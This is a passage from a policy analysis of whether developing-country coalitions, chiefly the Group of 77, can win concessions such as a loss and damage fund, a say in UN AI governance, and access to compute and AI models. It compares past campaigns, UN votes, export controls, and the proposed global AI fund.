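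A negotiator from a developed country told Chatham House that the talks had been "going nowhere", that the summit might have failed on emissions too, and that a new fund was still not an "optimal" solution. So the Group seems to have won by making it risky to refuse the fund, without changing many minds about it.

The text the G77 won did not settle who would pay into the loss and damage fund. A committee spent the next year working out the details but, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), could not get developed countries to commit to anything beyond initial contributions. All payments are voluntary. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 board seats, but they had to accept the World Bank as the fund's host for at least four years. They feared this would make the fund less accountable to them, while richer countries argued that the Bank would get it running sooner and attract more money.

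The first pledges came at the next summit, in Dubai in 2023, and reached about $661 million. The United Arab Emirates, a member of the Group of 77, promised $100 million, as much as Germany. The United States promised $17.5 million and has since left the fund's board. New pledges over the following two years came to only about $144 million.

| The fund's money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total pledged | $822 million |
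| Pledged without a signed agreement, July 2026 | $197 million |
| Signed but not yet received, July 2026 | $128 million |
| Set aside for a first round of grants | $342 million |
| Requests for that round | $2.8 billion |
| Estimated losses in developing countries by 2030 | $447–894 billion a year |

The total comes from Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027*, the estimate of losses from Climate Funds Update, and the other figures from Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026). The pledges so far would cover about 0.2 percent of one year's losses at the lower estimate. That estimate is uncertain, but even if it were ten times too high, they would cover only 2 percent.

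Affected communities had received no money by mid-July 2026, according to ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026). Floods on the Bhote Koshi river in Nepal and China killed more than 1,400 people in late August, and board members from the least developed countries, Africa and Asia-Pacific demanded an emergency meeting. On 22 October the board set aside $20 million for Nepal, which needs at least $4.7 billion to recover.

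ABC News' *UN climate fund promises just $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (2026) calls the $20 million the fund's first payout. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a campaign group's statement, points out that Nepal still had to submit a proposal and the board had to approve it before any money was paid. The group's convenor says developed countries agreed only while insisting the decision set no precedent. By then the board had 176 requests from developing countries and was due to consider more of them in December.

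Developing countries' seats on the loss and damage fund's board got them the meeting, but cannot secure contributions. In July, Palmuu reports, developed countries rejected a pledging event for 2026 and objected to a sentence "urging" new contributions instead of "encouraging" them. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the final text of the November climate summit in Antalya dropped even its reference to the importance of adequate and predictable resources. The Group could hold up a summit to get the fund created, but each contribution is a separate decision by a national government, and holding up another summit would be a drastic way to obtain one. An AI fund that relied on voluntary contributions would probably have the same weakness.

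### Comparing the cases

| Case | What could the coalition withhold? | Supply from outside the richer countries? | Voluntary funding? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs, 2001 | Consent to new trade talks | Yes, Indian generics | Yes, largely from donors | Cheap treatment for millions of people |
| Covid-19 waiver, 2020–22 | Little that richer states urgently needed | Partly, but few mRNA vaccines | Yes, for donated doses | A narrow waiver, too late to matter much |
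| Flu viruses, 2007–11 | Virus samples | Some, but most large producers were in richer countries | No, users of the network must pay | $28 million a year and an untested promise of vaccines |
| Climate damage, 2022 | Consent to the summit's decisions | No | Yes | A fund with $822 million in pledges and almost nothing paid out |

Patients gained the most from the HIV campaign, where producers outside the richer countries were ready to sell. The flu framework is the only one of these agreements that obliges companies to pay, and they must accept its terms to get virus samples. The climate fund had neither advantage. The Group was more united there than in the other cases, but its members have received the least.

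A coalition may not need all 134 members of the Group. The whole Group bargained over the climate fund, but African governments led at the WTO, with Brazil and India prominent among their allies, and Indonesia began the dispute over flu almost alone. Both smaller efforts later relied on support from many other countries.

Three successes show that developing countries sometimes obtain drugs, money or binding contracts from richer countries and their companies, but not how often, because they leave out campaigns that had similar advantages and lost. For example, the copper exporters Chile, Peru, Zaire and Zambia agreed to cut their exports in the mid-1970s, after OPEC's success, but could not keep the price up. Buyers had other sources and large stocks, and the exporters needed the income.

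Other causes are also hard to separate from leverage. Epidemics and floods brought publicity to all three campaigns, and richer governments may have given way partly because the immediate cost was low. The Doha Declaration required no payment, $28 million a year is a small sum for the drug industry, and governments could create the climate fund without contributing to it.

The two campaigns over medicines offer a somewhat better comparison, because much the same countries made similar demands in the same organisation. In 2001 they could already buy the drugs from India, and the text mainly protected them from being punished for it. In 2020 only a few companies knew how to make the newest vaccines, and a broader demand with about 100 supporters produced very little. The difference in supply cannot explain the whole result, because there was also much less time during Covid-19 and richer governments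 wanted the same doses for their own people.

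## What have developing countries asked for on AI at the UN, and how have they voted?

The Group of 77 has done most of its bargaining on AI at the General Assembly. It can outvote richer states there but, unlike at the 2022 climate summit, it cannot hold up a decision they need. Between March 2024 and August 2025 the Assembly adopted four texts on civilian AI without a vote. The United States then began opposing the UN's work on AI and forcing votes. In November 2026 a Russian draft that repeated many of the Group's own requests got only 79 votes in committee, because dozens of the Group's members abstained or voted against it.

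### The two resolutions of 2024

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and 123 countries co-sponsored it, including China, according to *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, an Associated Press report in Asharq Al-Awsat. The resolution is mainly about how people should use AI. In its strongest passage, quoted in Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Assembly called on states and others to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that put human rights at undue risk. It also urged governments, companies and researchers to develop ways of regulating AI. It asked states to help developing countries share in the benefits, but set no amount or deadline.

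China led the second resolution, which the Assembly also adopted by consensus, on 1 July 2024. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), had 28 sponsors. Of these, 27, counting China, were on the Group's membership list, and the other was Kazakhstan. The resolution is more about acquiring AI than restraining it. The Assembly said that governments should widen access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills, and that developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", should offer training, joint research and technology transfer. It also encouraged governments to promote linguistic diversity in the data that developers use to train language models.

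One paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. It was probably aimed at American limits on selling advanced chips to China, though it does not mention them.

The Chinese text is weakest on technology transfer, the Group's oldest demand. It encourages transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase meaning that the technology's owner, in AI often an American or a Chinese company, has to consent. In the 1980s the Group had held out for a legally binding code on technology, but 27 of its members put their names to this wording.

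Most of the other paragraphs encourage or call upon someone to act, but the last instructs the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity.

### The Global Digital Compact and the two new bodies

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a declaration on reforming international cooperation. An annex, the Global Digital Compact, contains the first commitments on AI that all UN members negotiated together as part of a wider digital programme. Governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. They also promised partnerships to widen access to open models, training data and compute, and asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to pay for AI capacity-building. The Compact is not a treaty, and it does not specify how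 much compute anyone should provide.

On the day the Pact was adopted, Russia tried to add a paragraph against UN interference in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Many developing countries care a great deal about non-interference, but they did not want Russia to reopen a text they had spent months negotiating.

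The Compact left the details of both bodies to further talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led. Kenya negotiated for the Group. After eight months, the Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025. Speaking for the Group that day, Iraq's delegate said it had wanted strong provisions on capacity-building, a meaningful role in nominating the experts, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies under the control of governments. The delegate said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility", but that nobody should take this as willingness to give up its core priorities (Group of 77).

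| What the Group sought | What the resolution provides |
|---|---|
| Strong capacity-building provisions | A place on the Dialogue's agenda, without guaranteed money |
| A part in nominations | Governments may nominate experts, the Secretary-General proposes a list of 40, and the Assembly appoints them |
| A clear outcome for the Dialogue | A summary by the two co-chairs, and later consultations on shared priorities |
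| Continuity under governments' control | Yearly meetings, three-year terms for the experts and a link to the review of the Compact |

The Group did better on procedure than on resources. Its members can nominate experts and vote on the list, and one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs comes from a developing country. But a co-chairs' summary only records what delegations said, so no government has to accept anything in it.

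The European Union welcomed the same resolution for different reasons. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the role of companies, researchers and campaigners in the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Group, by contrast, wanted governments in charge. The resolution gave each side something, since the experts serve in a personal capacity but governments appoint them.

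### The United States starts voting no

No delegation asked for a vote in August 2025, although Donald Trump had been back in office since January. That autumn, the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, after voting yes a year earlier. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation warned against a global regime that would "institute centralized control over a critical technology". A second resolution, on the risks of putting AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, passed by 118 votes to 9. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and North Korea, all members of the Group of 77, voted against it alongside nuclear powers such as France and Russia, the United Nations reported.

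The Second Committee was much less divided over civilian technology. In November 2025 it voted on its annual text on information and communications technologies for development. Only Argentina and the United States voted against, and only Israel abstained (UN General Assembly roll call). The United Kingdom and Ukraine voted in favour, as did Uganda, Viet Nam and Zambia, so the subject did not yet divide North from South.

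On 12 February 2026, the Assembly considered the 40 experts the Secretary-General had proposed for the Panel, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

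Paraguay, a member of the Group, voted with the United States against the list. Tunisia, another member, abstained. So did Ukraine, whose delegate objected to the expert Russia had nominated and to his links with a state-owned bank. Argentina had sided with Washington on four of the Group's economic texts three months earlier, but this time it either voted for the list or was among the 72 of the UN's 193 members that did not vote.

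Uruguay's delegate replied for the Group, regretting "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". She supported the whole list and repeated what the Group wanted from cooperation on AI: capacity-building, affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data (Group of 77). China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

The United States lost because it was trying to stop something that an Assembly majority can do alone. The EU welcomed the Panel in a joint statement with Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea, Switzerland and several others, so the result was not a victory for the Group over the North. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said the Panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity (Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*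 (2026)). The Panel gives countries better information, which is useful, but it does not give them the technology.

### What the Group asked for in 2026

The Group set out its requests at three meetings linked to the Dialogue. At the first consultations in January, it said that talks on governing AI "must be accompanied by" finance, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries" (Group of 77). It also welcomed the Secretary-General's report on voluntary financing, which was requested in the Compact.

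The Group of 77 presented its fullest list of requests on 8 May, at a preparatory session in New York. It asked for equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory access to data, computing resources and "foundational models", the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses. It also asked for technology transfer on fair and equitable terms, and for "adequate, predictable and accessible" finance. The Group wanted a part in writing technical standards as well as in the decisions of governments. It objected to measures that "restrict technology flows", a phrase broad enough to include export controls on chips (Group of 77).

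In the same statement, delivered jointly with China, the Group complained that a few countries and companies, "mainly from the North", control AI's data, computing power and infrastructure. China is home to several of those companies. The wording let every member agree to the complaint, but it leaves unclear whether Chinese developers are expected to share on the terms demanded of American ones.

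The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. The Irish Examiner covered it under the headline *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). According to the Group's summary, the experts found that AI capabilities, computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise were highly concentrated, and that countries differed widely in their access to AI and their ability to govern it. The Group said this confirmed what its members had been arguing. The complaint is harder to dismiss now that a panel of 40 independent experts has described the problem in similar terms, though this does not settle who should pay to fix it.

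Governments, companies and others then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Speaking for the Group, Uruguay's delegation named four priorities (Group of 77):

- make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, reaching universities, research centres and regulators, with technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure
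- put "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation
- use the Dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical cooperation, as well as to exchange views
- coordinate the Panel, the Dialogue and the rest of the UN system more closely

These requests are modest by the Group's historical standards. The finance is explicitly voluntary. The third and fourth priorities concern how meetings and UN agencies work, and could be met without any company or government giving anything up. The first priority still includes technology transfer, but only as one component of cooperation that "must remain" there, and it obliges no one to provide it. None of the four priorities mentions access to foundation models, which the Group had requested in May. The Group may not have dropped that request, since a short speech cannot include everything.

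In May the Group called for more than voluntary safeguards against harms such as bias and exclusion, saying that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". But it has asked for financial contributions that are both voluntary and predictable, which is a difficult combination to achieve, as the loss-and-damage fund's board has found.

One reason to ask for so little was that voluntary language helped texts pass without a vote in 2024 and 2025. Since then the United States has voted against even the appointment of experts, so softer wording no longer wins its consent. Softer wording may still keep the support of European countries, which would probably have to provide much of the money for any AI fund. Beijing would also be unlikely to welcome a binding duty to share models, which would apply to Chinese developers too unless the Group exempted them.

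The Group's requests are modest, but starting with training and partnerships might be sensible for a coalition that failed to get its codes of conduct and then lost the seabed treaty's promise of technology. Small requests are easier to grant, but the Group has no stronger means of enforcing them than it had for the large ones. At Geneva, it said the Dialogue should be judged by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology. That is a fair test, but a co-chairs' summary cannot provide that access.

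The General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the annual general debate in September, up from five delegations four years earlier and more than spoke about climate change (Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026)). Many treated it as a question of governance, and some leaders spoke mainly about safety. The Group's foreign ministers, who met the same week, said that "inequitable structures" in the trade, financial, monetary and technology systems had led to the Group's founding and persist today (Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026)).

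### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia then brought its own AI resolution to the Second Committee. The draft supported the Panel and the Dialogue and reviewed their first year. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ. All except Belarus belong to the Group, but the Group as a whole did not sponsor the draft.

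Most of the requests in Russia's draft resolution on AI were familiar. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, lists technology transfer, building technological capacity, protecting cultural and linguistic diversity, strengthening "digital sovereignty" and closing the digital divide, with the UN as the central coordinator. The draft excluded military uses.

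During the talks, other delegations accused Russia of setting up a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue, and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said he had removed the most contentious provisions and had not meant to break the consensus on AI. He argued that some states simply did not want a UN text that put developing countries' needs first or expressed concern about the concentration of technology.

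The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported the result at 04:49 GMT that day, when it was still 24 November in New York.

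Sputnik and the other two Russian outlets give 42 abstentions. The UN's figure is more likely to be right, because it brings the number of states taking part to 183, the same as for a text on sand and dust storms that the committee approved at the same meeting, and one fewer than for a trade text. The Russian figure would mean that five more delegations took no part in the AI vote. The difference does not change the result, but it slightly affects any estimate of how the Group divided.

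The totals show that the division was large. At least three of the 79 states in favour were not members of the Group: Russia and Belarus, assuming they voted for their own draft, and Mexico, which left in the 1990s. So at most 76 of the Group's 133 voting members (57 percent) voted yes, and at least 57 did not. Only ten UN members missed the vote, so at least 47 of the Group's members voted no or abstained. On the Russian count, the minimum would be 42.

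Most of them probably abstained. Paraguay is the only Group member that EconoTimes names among the opponents. The 57 votes against could have come almost entirely from states outside the Group, including EU members, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland.

At the same meeting, the committee approved its yearly text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against it, and of these only Argentina belonged to the Group. The trade text got 55 more votes in favour than the AI text, although nearly the same number of states took part in each vote.

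| Text | Result | Group members known to have dissented |
|---|---|---|
| American AI resolution, March 2024 | Consensus | None |
| Chinese AI resolution, July 2024 | Consensus | None |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Consensus | None on the final text |
| Panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | Consensus | None |
| Appointment of the Panel, February 2026 | 117-2-2 | Paraguay against, Tunisia abstaining |
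| Russian AI draft, November 2026 | 79-57-47 | Paraguay against, Zambia abstaining, at least 45 others |
| Trade and development, November 2026 | 134-3-47 | Argentina against |

The committee put 12 of 13 texts to a vote at this meeting and nine of 12 in the previous batch, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), so the fact that the AI draft went to a vote means little. The draft was unusual in how many states other than the United States refused to support it.

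### Disunity over AI, or objections to this text?

The Group may have split because its members agree about AI only in general terms. The Russian draft was more pointed than the Group's own statements, at least before the cuts. The American delegate complained that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. A member that buys its AI from American companies might see no advantage in promoting open-source alternatives or "digital sovereignty", and a government that hopes for an American data centre might prefer not to vote against the United States over a resolution that would bring it nothing. Paraguay has now opposed both AI texts that went to a vote, so its position looks settled.

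The other explanation is that members objected to who had written the text and how. Their stated reasons mostly support this. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the resources that developing and least developed countries would need to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, due in 2027. It was objecting that the draft did too little for poor countries. Zambia had co-sponsored the Chinese resolution in 2024 and voted for the technology text in 2025, so it had probably not turned against sharing AI. Mexico, which is outside the Group, voted yes but asked delegations to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given to the Panel and the Dialogue.

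The opponents' reasons were partly procedural too. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland said for the EU that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN digital process before delegations had discussed its substance. It probably meant the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. Procedural objections can hide substantive ones, as Chumakov suspected, and richer governments that dislike technology transfer have a reason to talk about process instead. But that explanation fits the Europeans better than the Group's abstainers, who had been asking for technology transfer all year.

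India complained that the trade text failed to distinguish between farm support that distorts trade and public food stocks, but voted for it anyway. Zambia, which thought Russia's text left out something important, abstained on it. Members seem willing to overlook defects in a text that the Group has traditionally put forward as its own, but they did not do so for Russia's.

Older votes on Russian digital proposals partly support this view. In December 2019 the Assembly approved a Russian plan to negotiate a treaty on cybercrime by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, the same number in favour as for the AI draft. But a year earlier a Russian resolution on information security had passed by 119 votes to 46, so Russian sponsorship has not always put developing countries off. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may have made them warier, and in 2026 Russia was also proposing to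 comment on two bodies that most of them had just helped to set up.

The sponsor and the procedure probably explain more of the split than disagreement over AI does. Nearly all the draft's main requests appear in the Group's own statements, and a technology text with a different origin had passed a year earlier with almost no dissent. But this is not evidence that the Group would stay united if an AI text required its members to give something up, since none has so far. The Group also has not put the demands of its May statement into a resolution of its own, perhaps because it was saving its effort for the Dialogue and the review of the Compact, or because its members could not agree on a text.

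The full Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December. Members often repeat their committee votes in the plenary, but they can change them, and 79 votes would be enough to adopt the text there as well. The 2019 cybercrime resolution began with equally narrow support and led, five years later, to a treaty that the Assembly adopted without a vote. But that resolution set up a negotiating committee, and many of the states that voted against it took part because they expected the treaty to matter. The AI draft supports existing bodies and doesn't open treaty negotiations, so its opponents lose little by ignoring it.

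## Could a coalition obtain compute and access to models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. It counts chips by owner rather than location, so those in a Microsoft data centre in Johannesburg count as Microsoft's. A coalition that wants compute therefore has to deal mainly with a few companies and the American government.

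Counting by location gives different shares. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* maps 482 computing clusters from Epoch AI's data and puts 77.6 percent of their computing speed in the United States and 10.8 percent in China. Everywhere else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf, has the remaining 11.6 percent. The sample leaves out clusters whose location or speed is not public, and Chinese owners disclose little, so China's real share may be higher. A third measure is the compute that developers used to train leading models. In August 2026 the writer Dror Poleg found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

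Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world has the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Analysts use the H100, a chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power.

### Members that already have large facilities

China has by far the most compute of any country on the Group's membership list. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the most ambitious plans among the others. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 are among the partners in a first one-gigawatt cluster. Malaysia and Singapore host large data centres, many of them for foreign companies. Hosting brings tax revenue and some influence over the owner, but it does not entitle local universities to use the chips.

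India instead has a public pool of about 18,000 chips, according to *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), though Indian officials gave a figure of 38,000 at around the same time. Private companies own and run the chips, while the government pays for part of their use and decides who gets access. Start-ups and researchers get subsidies of up to 40 percent, or 100 percent if they are building foundation models, and the companies that benefit give the government a stake of roughly 2 to 4 percent. India can do this because it has a large budget, many engineers and a market that suppliers want, while most of the Group's members have none of these.

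Brazil and South Africa rely on public supercomputers. Brazil's largest public research machine for AI, Santos Dumont, belongs to a national laboratory and mainly serves academics. South Africa's national centre also serves researchers in neighbouring countries. These machines are small by AI industry standards. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, said in June 2025 that Brazil had 1 percent of the world's data centres but only 0.2 percent of its computing power, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). That share of You's total would be about 40,000 H100s for a country of more than 200 million people.

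### Seven forms of access

| Form of access | Who must agree | Rough cost | Could someone withdraw it? | Do American export controls apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | The seller, and Washington for some destinations | $40,000 per chip, installed | Not the chips, but the seller could end support | Yes |
| Renting cloud capacity | The cloud company | $2 to $3 per chip-hour in 2025 | Yes | Mainly to where the company puts its chips |
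| Donated credits | The donor | Free until they run out | Yes | As for renting |
| A shared facility | The host, the other members and the chip seller | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a large one | The host could restrict it | Yes |
| Pooled purchasing | The members and the seller | The usual price less any discount | Depends on what they buy | Depends on what they buy |
| Paid use of frontier models | The developer | A fee for each use | Yes | Rarely, but developers exclude some countries |
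| Open-weight models | The developer, once | The compute to run them | Not after download | No, once published |

Buying chips gives the most control, but there are few sellers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan. China's Huawei is the obvious alternative to Nvidia, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates its 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured by computing power. American export controls also limit how fast Huawei can expand, and Chinese developers want its chips too.

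Export controls affect the Group's members unevenly. At the start of 2026, the main American rule for countries other than China dated from October 2023 and required a licence to send advanced AI chips to more than 40 countries, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were not among them. A broader rule, which President Joe Biden's administration issued in January 2025, would have capped the chips that most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply.

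The United States can change such rules without consulting anyone, and it grants licences country by country. In November 2025 it allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Eight months earlier, the Emirates had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Few other G77 members could offer an investment of similar size, and a government that has obtained its own licence has less reason to press for licences for the others.

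Renting compute spares a country the cost of a data centre, and US export controls mostly cover where companies ship chips, not who uses them remotely. In January 2026, however, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access. A renter also depends on the supplier to continue the service. In July 2025, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services, although India had imposed no sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

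Donated credits let researchers use a company's machines for free. They cost the donor little when it has idle capacity, and they introduce future customers to its software. They suit a university project better than a hospital system, which has to keep running after the credits expire. The sums so far are small. At the June 2025 meeting, Canada's delegate announced $10 million from Canada and the United Kingdom for a compute network for developing countries. That amount would buy about 250 installed chips.

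Several groups have proposed shared computing facilities. In November 2026 participants at a UN summit in Barbados called for regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A civil-society statement reported by CADE calls for a "CERN for AI", with a central hub and a network of research centres. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has an annual budget of more than a billion Swiss francs because a treaty requires its member states to contribute. Nobody has proposed compulsory contributions to an AI facility. The host would also have physical control of the machines and could restrict other countries' access in an emergency, much as India halted vaccine exports in 2021.

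Paying to use a frontier model requires almost no local compute, but gives the developer the most control. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they are based, including any in Singapore or Kenya. Customers also cannot examine the model. The UN's scientific panel warned in July 2026 that poorer countries might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

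Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, and American controls do not cover technology that its owner has published. The user still needs hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on a single H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters and need at least 13 of these chips. In practice that means two servers with eight chips each, which together cost about $640,000, an amount a health ministry could afford. Serving millions of people at once would take many more chips.

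### The proposed Global Fund for AI

In September 2024 a UN advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". At the request of the Global Digital Compact, Secretary-General António Guterres set out financing options in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). He suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, spent over two to four years.

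Guterres sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would mainly help countries in the bottom tier reach the next one, with a national strategy, some trained staff, usable data and a modest amount of compute. Most recipients would probably be among the 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked or small islands. Brazil, India and Indonesia would therefore get little, although the Group relies heavily on its larger members' diplomats.

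Governments and foundations would provide most of the money as grants. Guterres also proposed several less usual sources, all of them voluntary:

- **A share of transactions.** Technology companies would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion a year would take $2 trillion of transactions.
- **Bonds.** Donor governments would sign binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the fund would borrow against them to spend the money sooner. This works for vaccines. Donors might be less willing to keep paying for chips long after they had become obsolete.
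- **Debt swaps.** A creditor would cancel a debt if the debtor spent an equivalent sum on AI. That relieves a budget, but does not bring in the foreign currency needed to import chips.
- **Contributions in kind.** Companies would offer credits, training or services at or below cost, in exchange for access to new markets and skilled people.

The last option comes closest to a bargain, since the companies would get something in return for their contribution. The first relies on goodwill. Guterres's model for the first is an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for health since 2006, but governments required passengers to pay it.

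At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for the full $3 billion for the fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July he told the Global Dialogue that he would "shortly" submit recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" beside private spending (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, also urged governments to establish the fund (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

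The fund was still a proposal in late November, when allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) described it without mentioning any pledges, so no money appears to have been pledged by December 2026. More than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN network on AI capacity-building, which costs them much less than contributing to the fund would. The fund will lose its main advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

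The United States is an unlikely donor. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). American companies could contribute without their government. They might prefer to give credits for their own services, which bring in customers, instead of cash that a UN committee could spend with a competitor.

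### What $3 billion would buy

In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. The whole fund would equal 2.6 percent of that, or a little over two days of sales, if it were $3 billion, and about 19 hours of sales if it were $1 billion.

At $40,000 a chip, including a share of the server, network and building, the fund could buy 75,000 chips if it spent nothing on training or data. That price is a round figure based on H100 prices, and newer chips cost more but also do more. The 75,000 chips would add less than 0.4 percent to the world's compute. They would draw about 100 megawatts, which would cost around $90 million a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Alternatively, the fund could rent about 46,000 chips for three years at $2.50 an hour each.

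| Use of the $3 billion | Chips | Chips for each of 92 countries |
|---|---|---|
| All of it on chips | 75,000 | About 800 |
| One-third on chips, the rest on skills, data and running costs | 25,000 | About 270 |

Even 270 chips would be valuable to a country whose universities have almost none. They could run several large open-weight models and adapt smaller ones to local languages, but they could not produce a competitive frontier model. An H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so 800 of them would perform around 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about eight times as many.

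If all 75,000 chips worked together, they could perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in the same period, about 11 times as many as GPT-4's training required. This is the best argument for pooling, though the total would still fall short of the largest training runs of 2025. Pooling would also require 92 governments to agree on one site, one model and one team of engineers. The Group has usually kept its members together by including something for each of them, which here would mean dividing up the chips.

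### A vaccine alliance for compute

*Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, from Steibel's institute, ITS Rio, proposes a different way of pooling, modelled on Gavi, which has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. Gavi collects multi-year funding pledges and combines many countries' orders to negotiate lower prices. Recipients pay part of the cost, and their share rises as they get richer. A compute alliance would do the same with chips or cloud time, and would set up regional centres to train people to use them. Steibel suggested that one group raise the money, another decide what to buy and a third decide how to share the compute.

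Gavi's negotiating power comes from its size. Steibel says it buys more than a third of the world's vaccines each year. A compute alliance spending $3 billion over two to four years would account for only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of Nvidia's sales if the company's revenue stayed at its November level, so losing the order would barely affect Nvidia.

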